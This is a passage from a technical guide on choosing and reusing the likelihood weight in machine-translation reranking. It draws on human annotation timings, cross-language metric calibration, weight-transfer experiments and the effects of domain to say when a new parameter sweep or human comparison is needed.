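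*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides timings that help estimate annotation time. Professional translators marked errors in English–Japanese translations and scored them. They took 77.8 seconds per translated segment when they saw one translation at a time, 55.4 seconds with two side by side and 53.7 seconds with three. Showing three also brought different annotators' scores closer together. At 55.4 seconds per segment, evaluating both translations in each of 980 pairs would take about 30 hours.

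The same study found that a translation's position on the screen had little effect. But a stronger translation nearby slightly lowered the others' scores, so every finalist should appear in the same comparisons.

A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that two weights are equally good. If 780 untied pairs split evenly, the true preference could still plausibly be anywhere from 46.5% to 53.5%. That range may be narrow enough for the developer to choose the larger β and accept a possible small loss.

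### Reusing a weight

A weight chosen for one language may not suit another. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) warn in *XQ-MEval* that metrics can give different scores to equally good translations in different languages. In the WMT 2025 data that Kanojia and colleagues analyzed, the translations that people rated highest had nearly the same average human score for Czech–German (98.7) and English–Japanese (98.4), but their MetricX error scores were 3.98 and 6.11.

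A constant difference of this kind doesn't affect β, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the ranking unchanged. If the typical spread of scores differs, a reasonable starting point is to rescale β in proportion to that spread, though this corrects only for scale. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that the best selection temperature, which plays the role of β, rises as the reward becomes less accurate. A language where the metric is unreliable should therefore need a larger β than rescaling alone would give.

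Kanojia and colleagues directly tested whether weights transfer between languages, but their weights were on different metrics and did not include a likelihood weight. They fitted the weights to human ratings for six language pairs and tested them on a seventh, repeating this for all seven. The exact values evidently mattered little, since the fitted weights had an average correlation of 0.370 with human ratings, compared with 0.358 for equal weights and 0.346 for MetricX alone.

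They chose MetricX as the only metric for the final selector, alongside the language penalty and a few tie-breaking rules. A later human evaluation showed that this choice could go badly wrong on new data. When the selector kept a translation from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the result was within two points of the strongest systems on a 100-point scale. When it kept one from a specialized open translation model, the result was 14 to 17 points lower, and 24 points lower for transcripts of speech. The earlier ratings covered only seven of the 16 language pairs and didn't include the pairs with the most wrong-language output.

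The evidence on the effect of domain is mixed. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues collected 18,800 human annotations and report in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that people disagree with metrics on unfamiliar domains. Kovacs and colleagues found no clear effect of domain on how well single-metric selection worked, but they compared domains for only two language pairs. In Kanojia and colleagues' work, 127 of the 154 documents flagged for the wrong language were speech transcripts. A developer moving to a new domain should at least repeat the degeneracy checks there.

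A new metric version requires a new sweep even if its scores have the same range, because its errors may be smaller or different. So does a new reference model, a longer candidate list or a different sampling method. For a reranker, the automatic part of the sweep takes little compute. If the old weight still passes the checks and the newly chosen weight selects mostly the same translations, there is little reason to run another human comparison. If the selections differ substantially, it makes sense to have people compare the translations from the old and new weights.
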